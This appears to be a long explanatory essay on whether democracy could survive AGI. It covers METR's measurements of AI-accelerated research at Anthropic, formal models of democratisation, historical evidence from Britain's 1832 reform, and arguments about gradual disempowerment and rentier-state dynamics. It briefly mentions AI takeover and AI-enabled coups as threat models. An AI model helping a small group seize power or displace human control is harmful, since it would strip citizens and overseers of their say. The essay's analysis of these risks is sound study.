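# Would democracy survive the arrival of AGI, or would power pass to companies or totalitarian states?

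## The question and the terms it uses

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI that can do nearly all economically valuable mental work at least as well as people. Several companies are trying to build it, and there is a small but growing literature on what would happen to democratic government if they succeeded. Political parties mostly argue instead about how to tax AI companies, which jobs to protect and how strictly to regulate. In doing so, they assume that democratic institutions will last through an intelligence explosion, a period in which AI does AI research and progress accelerates until years of advances happen in months. They also assume that politics within those institutions will still divide into left and right.

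Either assumption can fail without the other. A country might keep free elections while its parties regroup around a new issue, such as whether AI or humans should run public services. Or the old parties might keep contesting elections whose results no longer change much.

### What the words mean

Definitions of AGI differ in ways that matter politically. *Can Democracy Survive Artificial General Intelligence?* (Lazar and Pascal, 2024) defines it as a system that can perform any cognitive function at least as well as the median human. Such a system could replace most clerks, but a government would still want its best generals and tax lawyers. Under the stricter definition above, an accounting firm could hand over all its desk work, from bookkeeping to advising clients, without losing quality. Both definitions cover only mental work, so a state with AGI but no capable robots would still need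 people to guard prisons and carry rifles.

An intelligence explosion would be like the progress from the first ChatGPT in late 2022 to the AI agents of early 2026 happening between January and June of a single year. A milder threshold is easier to measure. *Forecasting the Impacts of AI R&D Acceleration* (2025), a pilot survey by METR, a nonprofit that tests AI systems, asked forecasters about a more than threefold rise in the rate of progress, which means more than three years of past improvement every year. Parliamentary terms would stay the same length, so at three times the pace, a four-year term would span twelve years of progress at the earlier rate.

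Democracy here means a system in which citizens can remove those who govern them through regular, contested elections protected by law. For example, British voters removed the Conservatives in July 2024, and Rishi Sunak left Downing Street the next day. A totalitarian state is a dictatorship that tries to control all organised social life, not only politics. The standard example is Stalin's Soviet Union, where the party ran the trade unions, the newspapers and the youth clubs. Pinochet's Chile was a brutal dictatorship but falls outside the definition, because the Catholic Church kept its own organisation and used it to help the regime's victims.

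In left-right politics, parties compete mainly over how far the state should redistribute income and control markets. For example, one party wants to raise the top rate of income tax to pay for hospitals, and its rival promises to cut it. Political scientists trace this contest largely to the cleavage between workers and owners. A cleavage is a lasting social division around which parties form. AGI would strain this one, because workers whom nobody needs to employ cannot strike. But it would not obviously end the division, since people living on state benefits and people living on shares would still want different tax rates.

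### Holding office and holding power

A person holds office if they occupy a post with legal authority, and holds power if they can get decisions carried out, even against resistance. Usually the same people have both, but a person can have one without the other. King Charles III signs every British law but doesn't decide what becomes law. Deng Xiaoping gave up his last state post in 1990 but was still setting the course of Chinese economic policy two years later.

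The sociologist Michael Mann identified four sources of social power: ideological, economic, military and political. An election directly transfers only political office. Governments draw on the other sources through people who could refuse them, such as taxpayers and soldiers. Dorrell's *Would democracy survive an AGI-supercharged economy?* reports that taxes on employment made up just over 67% of government revenue in the United States in 2024, and 46% in Britain. A government that lost that income and depended on payments from a few AI companies would have much less power, even though it held the same office.

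Four outcomes follow from asking who can remove the officeholders and who controls the AI.

In an adapted democracy, voters can still remove governments, which keep final authority over the AI that does the country's work, though the institutions might look unfamiliar. Lazar and Pascal suspect that keeping control would mean rethinking constitutional democracy, and they want a publicly funded AI developer to work alongside the private ones.

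A state could rule without needing its citizens if AI generated its revenue and staffed its ministries, and AI and robots filled its police and army. It would then lose little if taxpayers, clerks or conscripts refused to cooperate. The rulers could be a whole governing party or a few people at its top, and they might stop well short of totalitarian control, since they could ignore citizens instead of organising their lives.

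Under company rule, the owners of the AI would decide what governments now decide. They might do so openly, as the East India Company did when it governed much of India with its own army and courts, or they might leave ministers in office who could not safely refuse them.

Elections that continue but decide little would be the hardest outcome to recognise, because the country would still pass every formal test of democracy. Governments that lost elections would leave office on schedule, but AI systems or officials beyond voters' control would set budgets and priorities.

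Different countries could end up with different outcomes, or a country could pass through one outcome on the way to another. All four outcomes assume that people keep control of the AI. A takeover by AI systems is a separate danger with its own literature, and it would make the question of which people rule irrelevant.

### Who raised the question

Political theorists had long worried about automation and democracy, but the question in its present form dates from February 2024, when Lazar, a philosopher at the Australian National University, and Pascal, a former White House adviser, published an essay on it. Harvard's Ash Center issued a second version, *AGI and Democracy*, dated March 2023. That date must be a mistake, since the text refers to 2023 as a past year.

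Lazar and Pascal objected partly that a few people at a few companies were deciding whether to build AGI at all, a choice they thought belonged to the public. They also argued that even an AGI that did exactly what people asked of it could end democracy. If it is better than most humans at every cognitive task, it will also be better at governing, which they describe as designing, implementing and enforcing rules. Clubs, schools and government agencies will therefore want to use it. Once it carries out tasks better than officials do, people will be tempted to let it choose the tasks, and later to let it set priorities. In this account, citizens give up self-government without anyone seizing power, because each step looks sensible.

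The argument is weakest where it moves from carrying out tasks to choosing them. Parliaments already let central banks set interest rates while keeping the right to change the banks' mandate. Lazar and Pascal reply that such a right is worth little if nobody uses it, citing decades of experience with automation in factories and algorithmic trading, where human overseers failed at the critical moment. But that evidence comes from operators watching machines. An opposition party has a motive to find fault that a bored operator lacks, so the comparison supports their worry but doesn't prove it.

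In 2025 several papers described other routes. Some dealt with gradual disempowerment, the slow loss of human influence as AI replaces people in the economy, the state and culture. Others dealt with AI-enabled coups, in which a small group uses AI in place of human supporters. Dorrell, a journalist, explained the economic version to a wider public. Forecasts of 20–30% annual growth come with the prospect of mass unemployment, which would raise spending on benefits while shrinking the tax base. A government could cover the shortfall by taxing AI companies, and might then listen to those companies more closely than to voters. Replies in 2026 led to a dispute about how much citizens' influence over the state had ever depended on their work.

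### How fast AI is improving in late 2026

The urgency of the question depends on how fast AI is improving. One measure comes from METR, which times skilled people on a set of mostly programming tasks and calculates how long a task, in human working time, a model can complete with a 50% success rate. The newsletter Understanding AI lists results of about 30 seconds for GPT-3.5, the model behind the original ChatGPT; 4 minutes for GPT-4 in March 2023; 40 minutes for o1 in December 2024; 3 hours for GPT-5 in August 2025; and 12 hours for Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 in February 2026. From GPT-4 onward, task length rose 180-fold in 35 months, doubling about every five months.

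The Decoder's *Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 can tackle some tasks lasting nearly five hours* reports that METR found this earlier model could complete tasks lasting 4 hours 49 minutes at a 50% success rate, but only 27 minutes at 80%. A ruler who hoped to replace civil servants with AI would care more about the 80% figure, because success half the time is a low standard for running a tax office.

The developers' own figures on AI's contribution to their research are more dramatic but less reliable. Anthropic reported that in the second quarter of 2026 its contributors merged eight times as much code per day as in 2021–2024. Kwa (2026), a METR researcher, calculated that under every economic model he tried, this implies each researcher's output more than doubled, provided the new code is as good and as concise as the old. Some of his colleagues disagree. In informal polls, Anthropic employees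 estimated that they worked up to twelve times as fast. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports that METR gave those answers very little weight because staff answered quickly and because a company does not speed up as much as its individual employees do. OpenAI says it is making strong progress towards an AI researcher by March 2028, according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*.

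In November 2026 many outlets reported that Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast as before. METR had reached that conclusion, but with qualifications that the headlines left out. In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, the blogger thezvi quotes METR as saying that the doubling applies to "well-specified tasks", that the comparison is with March 2024 to October 2025, and that it would not be surprised if the true figure were nearer 1.3 or 3. The main published evidence is Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmark scores into one number. METR found that the index has grown 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as it did before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8.

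Readers cannot check much beyond that. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) opens with a notice that Anthropic redacted a majority of the evidence METR found most informative. Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic, defended the redactions in a statement in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), saying the details were commercially sensitive and might show competitors how to go faster. His reasons may be good, but legislators and voters still need a company's consent to learn how quickly the technology is moving. This is a small, present-day case of the gap between office and power.

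METR guesses that AI itself accounts for perhaps 80% of the current acceleration, according to CNA's *Anthropic's models improving nearly twice as fast with help from AI*. On the simplest reading, the pace would have risen to about 1.2 times the old rate without AI's help, and AI raised it to 2 times. METR also found that AI could not yet make highly significant contributions on its own to the most important stages of model training. People still run the process, so this is not an intelligence explosion, though it may be the approach to one. A doubling also falls short of the threefold threshold in METR's 2025 survey. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) calls it plausible that Anthropic's mid-July models had already crossed its early-warning threshold.

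Whether the whole field is accelerating is still disputed. Epoch AI, a research institute, fitted competing curves to four measures of capability, tested how well each curve predicted data not used to fit it, and found strong evidence of acceleration in three of the measures. It linked the change to reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering. thezvi, who thinks the acceleration is plain, concedes that the publicly released models alone would fit a single jump with no lasting change of pace, so the case for acceleration rests partly on models that outsiders cannot use. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), a secondhand summary with no named author, gives METR's ratio as 1.4 when models from all developers are included. METR warned that the earlier period may have been unusually slow and that the index covers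 tasks that are easy to check.

Todd's best guess in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?* is that Anthropic's version of the index contains more coding and agentic work than Epoch's. Growth on such tasks is good evidence about how useful AI is in AI research, but weaker evidence about whether AI could soon run a government ministry.

### Why no single kind of evidence is enough

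No country has been through the arrival of AGI, so there is no record of whether democracies survive it. Even the present is hard to measure. METR had access to one company's internal data for eleven weeks, and the top of its plausible range was still more than twice the bottom.

Formal theory can show what would follow if rulers needed fewer people, but not whether that will happen. Threat analysis sets out the steps by which a group might take power, but provides little evidence of how often anyone would complete them. Evidence of actual outcomes comes from history and statistics, where the closest cases are rentier states, which live on income such as oil revenue that they can collect without most of their citizens. The comparison is limited because AGI, unlike oil, might write laws and watch dissidents. Studies of deployed systems, such as police cameras in autocracies, show how real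 governments use AI, but that AI is far weaker than AGI.

Experiments can isolate a cause, such as whether a chatbot changes a voter's mind, but they involve small stakes and short periods. Conflicts between states and companies show which side has given way so far, while states still control the courts and armed force. Elections and surveys record the choices and opinions of voters, most of whom still live in an economy that needs their work. Scenarios and forecasts address the future directly, but nobody can yet check their accuracy.

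These kinds of evidence have different weaknesses, so it helps to use them together. If a mechanism appears in a formal model, in the history of oil states and in how autocracies behave today, it has passed three tests that would not all fail for the same reason. A mechanism found only in scenarios has not been tested in any of these ways.

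## Why rulers have accepted democracy: two formal models

Many democracies began with a decision by people who stood to lose from it. In 1832, for example, a British parliament of landowners, lawyers and career soldiers roughly doubled the electorate. Most formal theories of democratisation explain such decisions by something that rulers needed or feared from ordinary people, and AGI might remove that need or fear.

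### A threat that comes and goes

In *Economic Origins of Dictatorship and Democracy*, Acemoglu and Robinson (2005) divide society into a rich elite, which rules, and a poor majority, which has no vote. The elite wants low taxes, and the majority wants high taxes that pay for benefits. The majority can get its way only through strikes, riots or, in the extreme, revolution.

Acemoglu's MIT lecture slides, *Institutional Change, Democratization and Persistence* (2026), give the simplest version. In this model, a revolt always succeeds but permanently destroys part of the economy, and the citizens share what remains. The citizens therefore gain from a revolt when the elite's share of income is larger than the share of output that the revolt destroys. If the elite has 60 out of a total income of 100 and a revolt destroys 40, the citizens' income rises from 40 to 60.

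In most years citizens can't rise up against the elite, because each person would rather leave the danger to others. Occasionally a war, a failed harvest or a depression brings enough people onto the streets at once. The elite would then like to buy them off, but this works only if the citizens believe the payments will continue after they go home.

Suppose such a threat arises at random in half of all years, and people value each year's income at 90% of the previous year's. In a threatened year, the elite offers to tax itself and raise the citizens' income from 40 to 61. The citizens know that the elite will have no reason to pay in quiet years. The offer is therefore worth about 52 a year to them, averaged over the future with nearer years counting for more. A revolt is worth 60, so they revolt. If the elite gives them the vote instead, they can set the tax themselves every year and keep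 their income at 61, so they no longer gain by revolting.

Acemoglu also considers the case where citizens can punish a broken promise by revolting at the next opportunity. The elite can then credibly promise somewhat more, but only up to a limit.

Oddly, the model implies that citizens who could threaten the elite every year would not need the vote, because the elite would never stop paying them. Democracy arises when people have power now but expect to lose it. Workers who expect to be replaced are in that position, so they have a reason to demand stronger political rights while they can still strike.

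Those rights would help them only if the elite could not later take the rights back. Acemoglu and Robinson give two reasons why the franchise lasts. Parties and trade unions form around it and fight to keep it, and the majority may gain more control over the army. Automation could weaken both, because a union of people without jobs has little labour to withhold, and the majority may not control a robot army. Democracy can also collapse, and Argentina moved back and forth between elected and unelected governments for most of the twentieth century. Acemoglu and Robinson explain coups by a similar lack of trust. An elite that has the army temporarily on its side stages a coup because it doesn't trust the majority to keep taxes low once the soldiers are back in barracks.

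### How automation changes the calculation

Real revolts often fail. If a failed revolt leaves the citizens with nothing, revolting raises their expected income only if their income after a successful revolt, multiplied by the chance of success, exceeds their present income. With an elite share of 60% and 40% of output destroyed, the citizens have 40% of output now and would get the remaining 60% if they won, so the chance of success must exceed 40/60, or two thirds. If automation moves income from wages to the owners of AI and the elite's share rises to 95%, the citizens have only 5% of output to lose, so any chance above 5/60, or about 8%, is enough.

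| Elite's share of income | Output that revolt destroys | Citizens' income now | Citizens' income after success | Revolt pays above this chance of success |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 40% | 40 | 60 | 67% |
| 95% | 40% | 5 | 60 | 8% |
| 95% | 90% | 5 | 10 | 50% |

Automation therefore strengthens the motive to revolt. But AI that reads messages, recognises faces and directs police drones may cut the chance of success. If that chance fell from 70% to 20%, the poorer citizens would still have reason to revolt. If it fell to 5%, they would have reason to revolt only if their share of income also dropped below 3%. The outcome depends on which falls further, their share of income or their chance of success. The chance of success may not fall at all, because new technology may also put powerful weapons within ordinary people's reach, as Goldstein and Salib point out in *Liberalism Forever*.

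The last row of the table covers the case where the AI's owners could disable it as they fled. A revolt might then destroy 90% of output, and its chance of success would have to exceed one half.

The sums also value a gamble at its average payoff. Most people are more cautious, especially when failure means losing everything. If citizens valued income at its square root, a common way of representing such caution, the two thresholds would rise from 67% and 8% to 82% and 29%. Growth could make citizens more cautious still, because in an economy ten times as large, a 5% share would be 50 instead of 5, which is more than they had before automation.

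A stronger motive to revolt doesn't necessarily produce democracy, either. If the citizens with an income of 5 have a 10% chance of revolting successfully in threatened years, revolt is worth an average of 6 a year to them, slightly more than their current income. The elite can prevent a revolt by giving them less than 2 of its 95 in each threatened year. Citizens can easily believe such a small promise, so the elite doesn't have to concede the vote.

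The elite can also use force. In Acemoglu's version, repression always works but costs the elite part of its income. The elite with 60 in the earlier example faces a certain revolt in half of all years, and democracy would cost it 21 every year. Repression costs something only in threatened years, so it is cheaper unless it uses up more than about 64% of the elite's income in each of them. For an elite with 95, democracy would have to cost at least 55 a year to satisfy the citizens, so the elite would be better off with repression even if that took its whole income in every threatened year.

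As these figures illustrate, democracy emerges in the model only when inequality is high enough that citizens would gain enough from revolt to threaten the elite, but not so high that the elite would lose too much from democracy to concede it. Acemoglu and Robinson list what has discouraged repression in the past: deaths, ruined property, sanctions like those South Africa faced in the 1980s, and the risk of failure. AI could weaken some of these deterrents while increasing inequality, and in the model both changes favour repression.

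### Elites that can outspend the vote

Citizens might keep the vote and still lose control of policy. In another model in Acemoglu's slides, which he and Robinson published in 2008, a few landowners spend money on informal power, such as lobbying, bribery and private militias. The landowners control policy whenever this power exceeds the citizens' power, which varies by chance and is greater by a fixed amount in a democracy.

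The landowners respond to democracy by spending more. Suppose the vote is worth 10 units of power, there are five landowners, and each unit of money buys one unit of power. Each landowner then spends 2 units more than under dictatorship, which cancels the vote, so the landowners get their way equally often under both systems. Their chance of control rises when they have more to gain, when money buys more power, and when there are fewer of them, because members of a small group are less tempted to leave the spending to others. A handful of AI companies could meet all three conditions.

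The result holds only if money buys as much influence in a democracy as in a dictatorship. If democratic law makes influence more expensive, for example through enforceable limits on political spending, the landowners win less often and elections matter again.

### How many supporters a ruler needs

Bruce Bueno de Mesquita, Alastair Smith, Randolph Siverson and James Morrow published a different model in 2003. Their selectorate theory starts from a leader who wants to stay in office. The selectorate is everyone with a part in choosing the leader, and the winning coalition is the group within it whose support the leader must keep. Goldstein and Salib give the example of a monarchy where both are small, because only nobles have a part in choosing the king and he needs the support of just over half of them.

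In a hypothetical country of 100 residents, the government has a revenue of 100. It can spend this on public goods that everyone enjoys, such as roads and clean air, or on private goods for its supporters alone, such as cash and villas. If it spends everything on public goods, each resident gets a benefit worth 5.

A ruler with a budget of 100 who needs 5 supporters can pay each of them 20 in private goods. They prefer that to roads worth 5 to each of them, so the other 95 residents get nothing. A ruler who needs 51 supporters could pay each of them only about 2. In this model, even a ruler who doesn't care about the public would then provide public goods, which also benefit the 49 residents who voted for somebody else. The switch comes at 20 supporters, when either method gives each supporter 5.

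Small coalitions also tend to be loyal. A supporter who helps a rival into office can't be sure of a place in the rival's coalition. If the rival picks 5 people at random from a selectorate of 100, the supporter's chance of being picked is one in twenty, compared with about one in two if the rival picks 51. An autocrat's general therefore risks more by changing sides than a voter in a democracy does.

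A ruler can gain a lot from needing fewer supporters. Giving each supporter a benefit of 5 takes the entire revenue of 100 when the coalition has 51 members, but only 25 when it has 5 members. The ruler can then keep the other 75 until a rival starts bidding for the same supporters.

In a democracy the law sets the size of the coalition, but somebody has to enforce the law against a ruler who ignores it. In the Philippines in 1986, Ferdinand Marcos claimed victory in a fraudulent election. Part of the army changed sides, other units refused to fire on the crowds protecting the rebels, and he fled the country. The voters' choice took effect because thousands of soldiers would not obey him. Officials can resist such a ruler more quietly by refusing to pay out money or carry out orders.

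Suppose that AI and robots did the work of those soldiers and officials. The law would still require 51 votes, but the only people who could remove the ruler by refusing to cooperate might be the 5 who controlled the machines. The basic model can't predict whether this will happen, because the size of the coalition is one of its assumptions, but it does predict that a ruler with a smaller coalition would move spending from roads to villas. The coalition could stay large if courts, the legislature and several independent agencies each had to approve what the machines did, because a ruler would then need the support of all of them and not just one group of engineers.

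A country with AGI might be so rich that its residents would live well without being able to remove their rulers. If each extra villa is worth less to the ruler's friends than the last, the ruler will eventually spend some money on public goods such as good hospitals.

### Rights in exchange for taxes and soldiers

In *Coercion, Capital, and European States* (1990), the historical sociologist Charles Tilly argued that European rulers came to need so many people because of war. Wars required money, food and men, most of which rulers had to get from their subjects. When people hid their goods, rebelled or refused to serve, rulers found it easier to bargain than to use force. In 1297, for example, Edward I of England needed money to fight in Flanders, so he reaffirmed Magna Carta and agreed to levy new taxes only with the consent of the realm.

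Rulers had to concede more as armies grew. States that conscripted ordinary men ended up giving them things such as pensions, schools and votes in return. In Britain, the 1918 act that gave the vote to nearly all men over 21 also gave it to 19-year-olds who had served in the war.

To get such a bargain, a group had to be able to withhold something the ruler was unwilling to do without. Russian tsars needed peasants at least as much as English kings needed merchants, but they let landlords bind the peasants to the land and took taxes and recruits by force. Merchants could move their money abroad or hide it, while serfs could do little except run away. Citizens might therefore lose their bargaining power well before AI did all their work, if it did enough for rulers to tolerate a strike.

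In Tilly's explanation, a state that no longer needs human soldiers or taxes on wages loses its reason to bargain with its citizens, even if they could still overthrow it. In Acemoglu and Robinson's revolution model, those citizens would keep their influence, at least in the years when they could organise.

### Tests of the revolution theory

Earl Grey, whose government passed Britain's 1832 Reform Act, explained it much as Acemoglu and Robinson would. He told Parliament in 1831, "The principle of my reform is, to prevent the necessity of revolution." But politicians warn of revolution partly to persuade, so economists have looked for evidence in what people did.

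In *Workers of the World, Unite!*, Aidt and Jensen (2014) studied the extension of the vote in two samples of European countries between 1820 and 1938. They used revolutionary events in neighbouring countries to measure how threatened each elite felt, because the prospect of reform can itself cause unrest at home. Reform was more likely when the neighbours were in revolt. In *The threat of revolution can play a pivotal role in spurring democratisation*, Aidt, Leon and colleagues put the increase in the odds of reform at 75%, which would raise a 20% chance of reform to about 30%. They found a similar link in sub-Saharan Africa between 1990 and 2007.

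This measure can't easily separate rulers' fear of revolution from reformers' hope. When Parisians overthrew their king in 1848, the news frightened ministers in other countries and also gave reformers an example to follow. Aidt and Jensen also found some evidence that war led to wider voting rights, which fits Tilly's account better than the idea that rulers feared revolution.

*Democratization Under the Threat of Revolution* (Aidt and Franck, 2015) provides a more detailed test, using the Swing riots by English farm labourers between August 1830 and the spring of 1831. The riots peaked between two general elections, the second of which was in effect a referendum on parliamentary reform, which the Whigs supported and the Tories opposed. Aidt and Franck mapped 2,818 riots and counted those within 10 km of each of the 244 English constituencies.

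Each additional nearby riot was associated with an increase of 0.47 percentage points in the share of seats won by Whigs and their Radical allies, after allowing for earlier results and local conditions. That share rose from 42.9% to 56.6% between the elections. By this estimate, the riots alone would have raised it to 48.1%. Aidt and Franck describe that as about half of the increase, but by their figures it is closer to two fifths.

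Riots might have broken out in places that were already turning against the Tories. To address this, Aidt and Franck used the fact that the riots began near Sevenoaks in Kent and spread along the roads. They predicted the number of riots in each constituency from its travelling distance to Sevenoaks, then related that prediction to the vote. The estimated effect became about five times as large, enough to explain the whole Whig gain. This estimate is less reliable, because places near Sevenoaks differ from distant ones, such as Cornwall, in many other ways. When Aidt and Franck also controlled for latitude and longitude, distance became a poor predictor of riots within 10 km.

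The checks on the smaller estimate are more reassuring. Riots between 50 and 75 km away had no clear effect, which suggests that people reacted to what they saw for themselves. The riots also had no clear connection with the election results in 1826 and 1830, before most of the riots happened, or with those in 1835.

So fear did move votes towards reform, but the labourers who rioted didn't get the vote. The electorate grew from 2–3% of the English population to 4–6%, and the new voters were mostly property owners and better-off tenants. In the model, the elite gives power to the people who threaten it, whereas in 1832 it gave power to people in the middle who might otherwise have joined the labourers. A government facing angry unemployed citizens after AGI could similarly make concessions only to engineers and small shareholders.

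The Whig leaders had also wanted limited reform long before the riots, partly because they expected the new voters to support them. Aidt and Franck's earlier paper, *How to get the snowball rolling and extend the franchise*, found that the threat of revolution affected the two parties differently and might have won over hesitant Whigs. Their 2019 paper, *What Motivates an Oligarchic Elite to Democratize?*, examines the Commons vote of 22 March 1831, when the reform bill passed by 302 to 301. It found that peaceful campaigning and mass support played an important part. Some members backed the bill for political advantage, especially where their counties stood to gain seats. Violent unrest in towns had some influence on members, but rural unrest did not.

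The rural riots may still have changed the election a few weeks after the March vote, since the members who voted in March had won their seats before most of the riots, and many lived far from them. Together, the studies suggest that fear played a real but partial role. They cover a period when a crowd could plausibly defeat the forces sent against it, so they can't show how elites behave when crowds no longer can.

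### Other reasons for sharing power

Modernisation theory, in which democracy follows from rising incomes, education and urbanisation, received little support in an earlier version of *Workers of the world, unite!* and only limited support in the first study of the 1832 reform. In other rival theories, the cause of democratisation lies within the elite.

Lizzeri and Persico, whose 2004 paper Acemoglu discusses, argue that part of the elite can gain from a wider franchise. With few voters, politicians win by handing out favours, and members of the elite who receive few favours still have to fund them. With many voters, favours become too expensive, so politicians offer public goods instead. Selectorate theory also predicts this shift, but here some of the elite want the larger coalition. This reason for democracy could survive automation. If AGI left the owners of land, chips and AI models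 with conflicting interests, some of them might prefer elections to a government that their rivals had bought.

Galor and Moav (2008) suggest that elites profited from extending the vote because it came with investment in workers' skills. Industrialists who needed literate workers to run their machines had reason to accept voters who would demand schools. AGI would remove this motive, because employers gain nothing from educating people they will never hire.

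The spread of ideas is harder to fit into either model. Acemoglu rejects the view that societies became democratic because they became more enlightened, arguing that it can't explain the timing of reform or why reform so often came amid conflict. But Acemoglu and Robinson accept that their theory explains votes for men better than votes for women. They suggest that women gained the vote as they entered the workforce and ideas about their role changed. In New Zealand, women won the vote in 1893 after mass petitions, without any threat of revolution.

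The political scientist Larry Diamond argued that democracy becomes stable only when people value it for itself as well as for its results. Acemoglu and Robinson quote him and reply that such beliefs exist but usually matter less than economic interests. If Diamond is right, soldiers, judges and engineers raised in a democracy might refuse to help dismantle it even when doing so would make them rich. That protection would last only as long as a ruler needed people in those jobs.

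## Whether citizens keep their bargaining power when their work is not needed

Citizens have bargaining power because they can withhold work, taxes, military service and obedience from their rulers, or threaten to revolt. Nurses use this power when they strike, and so do police officers who refuse to fire on a crowd. Three works from early 2025 argued that AGI would take most of it away, even in countries that kept their elections. The philosopher Goldstein and the law professor Salib replied to one of these works in August 2026, and much of their reply applies to the other two.

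### How citizens could lose their influence

According to the pessimistic argument in *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025), people currently keep governments and markets working in their interest in two ways. They do so deliberately when they vote or choose what to buy. They also do so unintentionally, because governments and markets have always needed human work, which has forced institutions to keep people alive, educated and fairly cooperative. The unintentional influence may be larger, but it is easy to overlook because no society has ever lacked it.

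Kulveit and colleagues draw on Tilly's argument that rulers granted rights because they needed taxes and soldiers. They add that officials and judges use discretion when they apply the law, and that even totalitarian states have had to recruit people for their security services.

Drago and Laine (2025) argue in *The Intelligence Curse* that large organisations look after people because people bring in taxes or profits and can threaten a leader's hold on power by voting or revolting. A government builds schools partly because the pupils will later pay tax. Silicon Valley companies have offered programmers free meals and laundry because the programmers could easily work elsewhere.

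The next premise is that AI could supply what citizens supply now. Earlier machines took over narrow tasks, such as weaving or arithmetic, and people moved to work that needed more thought, but AGI could do that work too. Drago and Laine expect a large firm to first hire fewer juniors, then lay off staff during a downturn, and later replace its managers, until only the top executives remain. They expect office work to go first because capable robots seem further away than AGI.

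Citizens could lose their bargaining power even if nobody wishes them harm. A ministry that automates its paperwork saves money, and a government that keeps human pilots may fear a neighbour that doesn't. Rulers would also find AI officials attractive because, as long as the rulers controlled them, they wouldn't take bribes or build their own followings.

People might become easier to replace even if AI doesn't improve, because they would have less reason to learn skills it already has. In programming contests, Google DeepMind's AlphaCode did about as well as the median entrant, and its successor beat 85% of entrants in 2023. Carvalho (2025), in *The Political-Economic Risks of AI*, points out that a school student who read about this would have less reason to learn programming. The same software might then beat 95% of the next generation.

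The last premise is that governments that no longer need their citizens will eventually stop serving them. Such a government would lose little by cutting citizens' rights, and spending on their education would bring in no extra tax. Parents might still want human teachers, as Drago and Laine say, but the government would have less reason to fund the schools.

This premise holds only if incentives prevail over laws and habits in the long run. Drago and Laine's evidence includes a study of ancient weapons. Bronze was scarce, so a small elite in chariots could dominate the battlefield. Iron later armed whole armies of foot soldiers, and power and wealth became less concentrated. The example supports the claim that technology affects whom rulers need, but it is little help in judging whether a modern constitution would give way to such pressure, or how long that would take.

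### Why one institution might not correct another

If companies stopped employing people, voters could vote to tax the companies and share out the money. Kulveit and colleagues doubt that this would work reliably, because companies also influence laws and voters. Tobacco companies spent decades using their profits to shape the law and public attitudes to smoking. AI companies with a much larger share of national income could lobby for rules that let them replace more workers, then spend the extra profits on more lobbying.

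Changes in culture could weaken democracy too. Beliefs and customs have always needed human followers, so those that ruined their followers tended to disappear. AI that wrote and spread stories by itself could keep a harmful ideology going even if it ruined its followers. If AI also chose most of people's news and provided much of their company, voters might find it harder to work out together what they wanted.

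People could lose influence in this way while their own culture thrived. Kulveit and colleagues compare this to the position of many Indigenous peoples in North America, who use modern tools to make more elaborate traditional art and share it more widely, yet remain marginal in the countries where they live.

Their most important argument is that redistribution would solve the economic problem by making citizens rely more on the state, just as the state came to need them less. A government that taxes workers has a reason to keep them productive and cooperative. If it instead taxed AI companies and paid every citizen an income, it would lose that reason, and it could threaten to stop paying people who caused trouble.

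### Different winners and different remedies

The three accounts disagree about who would end up with power. *Gradual Disempowerment* suggests that nobody might. Each AI system could do what its user asked while the economy as a whole drifted towards purposes that no person had chosen, so eventually even company owners and ministers could lose control. Drago and Laine expect the people who control governments, AI companies, land and energy to stay in charge, at least for a while.

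Carvalho, an Oxford economist, describes a merger of the AI industry with the security state. Fear of falling behind China leads the American government to exempt AI companies from rules on land, energy and data. The government also helps fund them, limits competition between them and guards their models against theft. The companies then buy up their suppliers and customers, or take their profits. A firm that has dismissed its staff and rebuilt its work around one AI system can't easily go back, so the AI company can keep raising the price. Economists call this the hold-up problem.

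In this scenario the industry could also withdraw its AI from a country, with the same effect as a national strike. Like Dorrell, Carvalho expects governments that lose income tax to come to depend on the companies, which would then have a say in public spending.

Carvalho also considers AGI cheap enough for individuals to run on their own computers. He thought this had become more likely after the Chinese company DeepSeek released its R1 model in January 2025. The leading developers would then be much weaker, but rich people could still stop needing everyone else. In his example, a family owns a car factory, and the government taxes its profits, its workers' wages and the family's purchases. The family then converts the factory to make robots, which grow its food and do its housework. It sells nothing and employs nobody, so those taxes raise no money.

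A government could still tax the family's land or count its robots. The example therefore shows the limits of taxing transactions, and a country could change its tax system in time. Carvalho calls his scenario a tail risk, an unlikely but disastrous outcome, whereas Drago and Laine present theirs as what happens if nobody intervenes.

The proposed remedies also differ. Carvalho emphasises competition policy, which would do little to stop the gradual loss of human influence that Kulveit and colleagues describe, because competition is one of the causes of that loss. Drago and Laine want developers to build AI that assists workers and, later, AI that answers to individual users. Kulveit and colleagues offer some proposals but say that nobody has a concrete and plausible plan for stopping the process.

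### What makes a state a rentier state

Both *Gradual Disempowerment* and *The Intelligence Curse* compare a future government living on AI revenue to a rentier state. In 1987, the economist Hazem Beblawi set out conditions for using the term. As Goldstein and Salib report them, the state must get most of its income from abroad, even if its domestic rents are large, and only a small share of the population can be involved in collecting that income.

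The usual example of a state that lives on rent is a Gulf monarchy that owns its oil, sells it to foreigners and needs few citizens to pump it. Rent from within a country is different because somebody there has to earn the money. A landlord in Manchester can collect rent only if the tenants earn a living, so a government that taxes the landlord still has a reason to care about the tenants.

By this definition, a country would not be a rentier state if its government taxed private AI companies serving the domestic market, but it might be one if its government owned an AGI and sold its services abroad. Goldstein and Salib are therefore right that Kulveit and colleagues use the term too broadly.

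But AGI may remove the reason for requiring foreign income. Until now, domestic production has depended on people's work. If machines did that work, a government could get all its income at home and still not need most of its citizens. Beblawi's other condition, how many people the government needs to get its money, would then matter more.

Drago and Laine suggest watching where tax revenue comes from. Corporate taxes made up 11.5% of government revenue in the average OECD country in 2022, while oil provides about 30% in Norway and 75% in Saudi Arabia. They would take a shift towards the oil states' pattern as a sign that the curse was beginning. Norway is an awkward case for this test because it is one of the world's strongest democracies despite its oil money.

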